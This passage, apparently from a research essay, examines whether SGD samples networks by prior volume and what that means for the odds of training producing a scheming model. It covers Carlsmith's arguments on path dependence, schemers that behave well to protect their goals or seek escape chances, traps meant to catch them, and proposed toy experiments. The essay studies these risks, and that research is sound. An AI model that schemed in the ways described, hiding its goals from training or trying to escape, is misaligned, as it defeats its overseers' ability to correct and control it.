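SGD also matched the posterior least closely when no single function dominated, for example when a fifth of the training labels were random. The match could also be weak if a thousand possible goals had similar volumes.

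Premise 1 also requires a close tie in training performance. Under the softer posterior, a schemer whose total training loss is 10 nats higher has its relative probability reduced by a factor of about 22,000, or 14 bits, which would outweigh its advantage in every row of the table. Carlsmith suggests that developers could deliberately make scheming reduce training performance more, for example by putting models under time pressure or by making real chances to escape hard to tell from traps.

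### Whether second-order effects decide what matters

Mingard and colleagues describe SGD's match with the posterior as a first-order effect and the influence of the optimiser and its settings as second-order. In an online discussion of the paper, one participant asked whether grokking was evidence against treating SGD as random sampling. If the generalising solution is simpler than the memorising one, random guessing should find it first, but in grokking the network memorises first.

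Another participant replied that people were taking the comparison with random sampling far too seriously. If someone asks GPT-3, an older language model, how many bonks are in a quoit, the first-order effect is enough to predict that it will answer in English rather than in random characters. Whether it answers "three" or calls the question nonsense may depend on second-order effects, and the participant thought most properties relevant to alignment were of this kind. The participant allowed that random sampling might strongly favour one of the two answers, and that SGD might favour it too.

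The objection is a good reason not to treat the existing experiments as evidence about honesty. But whether second-order effects decide the outcome depends on how far apart the volumes are. A tenfold preference in SGD would hardly matter if the volumes of honest models and schemers differed by 50 bits, but it could decide the result if they differed by 3 bits.

### What a positive result would change

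If SGD also sampled functions in proportion to their prior volume in large models, on inputs where different goals lead to different behavior, then the prior probability of each kind of goal would predict how often training produces it. That would make these probabilities worth estimating. For a model that starts from pretrained weights, researchers would first have to decide which prior to use.

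A positive result would also weaken arguments that depend on the path SGD takes, and Carlsmith uses the work of Mingard and colleagues this way. If SGD behaves as though it drew random networks until one performed well enough, it doesn't matter that real training builds a model step by step. He contrasts this with evolution, which seems to have trouble producing wheels because it must work through small changes. He regards the experiments as weak evidence that the path is unimportant, but he guesses that it matters.

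He discusses two ways the path could lead to a schemer. A model might acquire an ambitious long-term goal early on because the goal happens to go with high reward. Once it understood its situation, it would start to scheme, and its good behaviour might protect the goal from further training. Alternatively, a model might come to understand its situation while its goal still earned less than the maximum reward. SGD would then move it to the nearest goal that earned the maximum, which could easily be a schemer's, because such goals are so common. If SGD sampled by volume, neither the early goal nor the distance to other goals would affect the odds of getting a schemer.

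A positive result should make some people more worried about scheming and others less. Carlsmith thinks a direct comparison of finished models favours non-schemers, and that a schemer would most likely arise if SGD landed on a bad goal early and got stuck. On that view, learning that the path training takes doesn't matter should make scheming seem less likely. Someone who thinks schemers have the larger prior volume should become more worried.

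Sampling by volume would also make some safeguards less promising. Carlsmith proposes training against bad goals before a model understands its situation, while it has no reason to hide them. This depends on the order of training, which would not matter under such sampling. A schemer that could fit all the data would remain as likely as its prior volume implied.

A model might also have less reason to scheme. A common reason to scheme is to keep training from changing the model's goal, but Carlsmith points out that this motive weakens if SGD will keep simplifying the goal however well the model behaves.

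Sampling by volume doesn't mean that every training run gives the same result. *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* describes a world with minimal path dependence as one where outcomes are highly consistent across runs and the order of learning doesn't matter, but one of these properties can hold without the other. If the posterior is spread over many functions, separate runs will end at different ones even if SGD samples from it exactly. In the example with 12 extra bits and a = 1, about one run in five would produce a schemer. Carlsmith notes that copies of BERT, an early language model, sometimes generalised very differently despite being trained on the same data. This is compatible with the results of Mingard and colleagues.

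### An experiment with rival rules

A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay cites an experiment in which Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay at the right-hand edge of a video game level. The agent learned to go right instead of seeking the coin. Placing the coin at random in a couple of percent of the training levels fixed this. Byrnes replied that a schemer would collect the coin wherever it was, so no such examples could rule out a schemer.

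A small version of that problem could use the network with seven binary inputs, for which guess and check is feasible. Six inputs would carry data, and the seventh would be a flag that is always 0 in training. The training set would be all 64 combinations of the six data inputs, labelled by a simple rule such as "copy the third input". The functions that fit this training set differ only in their labels for the 64 inputs with the flag set to 1. One applies the same rule there, and the others do something else, such as always answering 0 or copying another input.

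Researchers could collect random networks that fit the training set and record how many keep the rule and how many switch to each alternative. They could then train networks from the same initial distribution and compare the proportions. This would test premise 2 on the inputs that ordinary test sets leave out.

The coding of the flag affects which weights are trained. If the flag is always 0 in training, the first-layer weights attached to it receive no gradient and keep their random starting values. If it is −1 in training and 1 afterwards, those weights do change. Running the experiment both ways would show how much the result depends on the coding.

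The next step could be to train small agents on a fixed set of recorded moves, in levels where the coin is always at the right-hand edge. Testing them in levels with the coin elsewhere would show whether each network heads for the coin or for the edge. If drawing weights at random were too slow a way to find networks that fit the recorded moves, a Wang-Landau walk could measure the volume of such networks at each rate of coin-seeking. If 60 percent of training runs produced a coin-seeker, 10,000 runs would determine that share to within about one percentage point.

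Training on the same examples in different orders would test for path dependence. Some runs could start with levels that fit both goals and end with the few that distinguish them, while other runs use the reverse order. If SGD samples by volume, the proportion of runs that learn each goal should not depend on the order, once every run fits the full training set.

None of these networks could plan to deceive anyone, so the experiment wouldn't test premise 4. Researchers could repeat the ordering part of the experiment with a language model by training it many times from the same pretrained weights on data that fits two goals. About 400 runs would be enough to estimate the share of runs that learn each goal to within five percentage points, but there would be no reliable posterior to compare it with.
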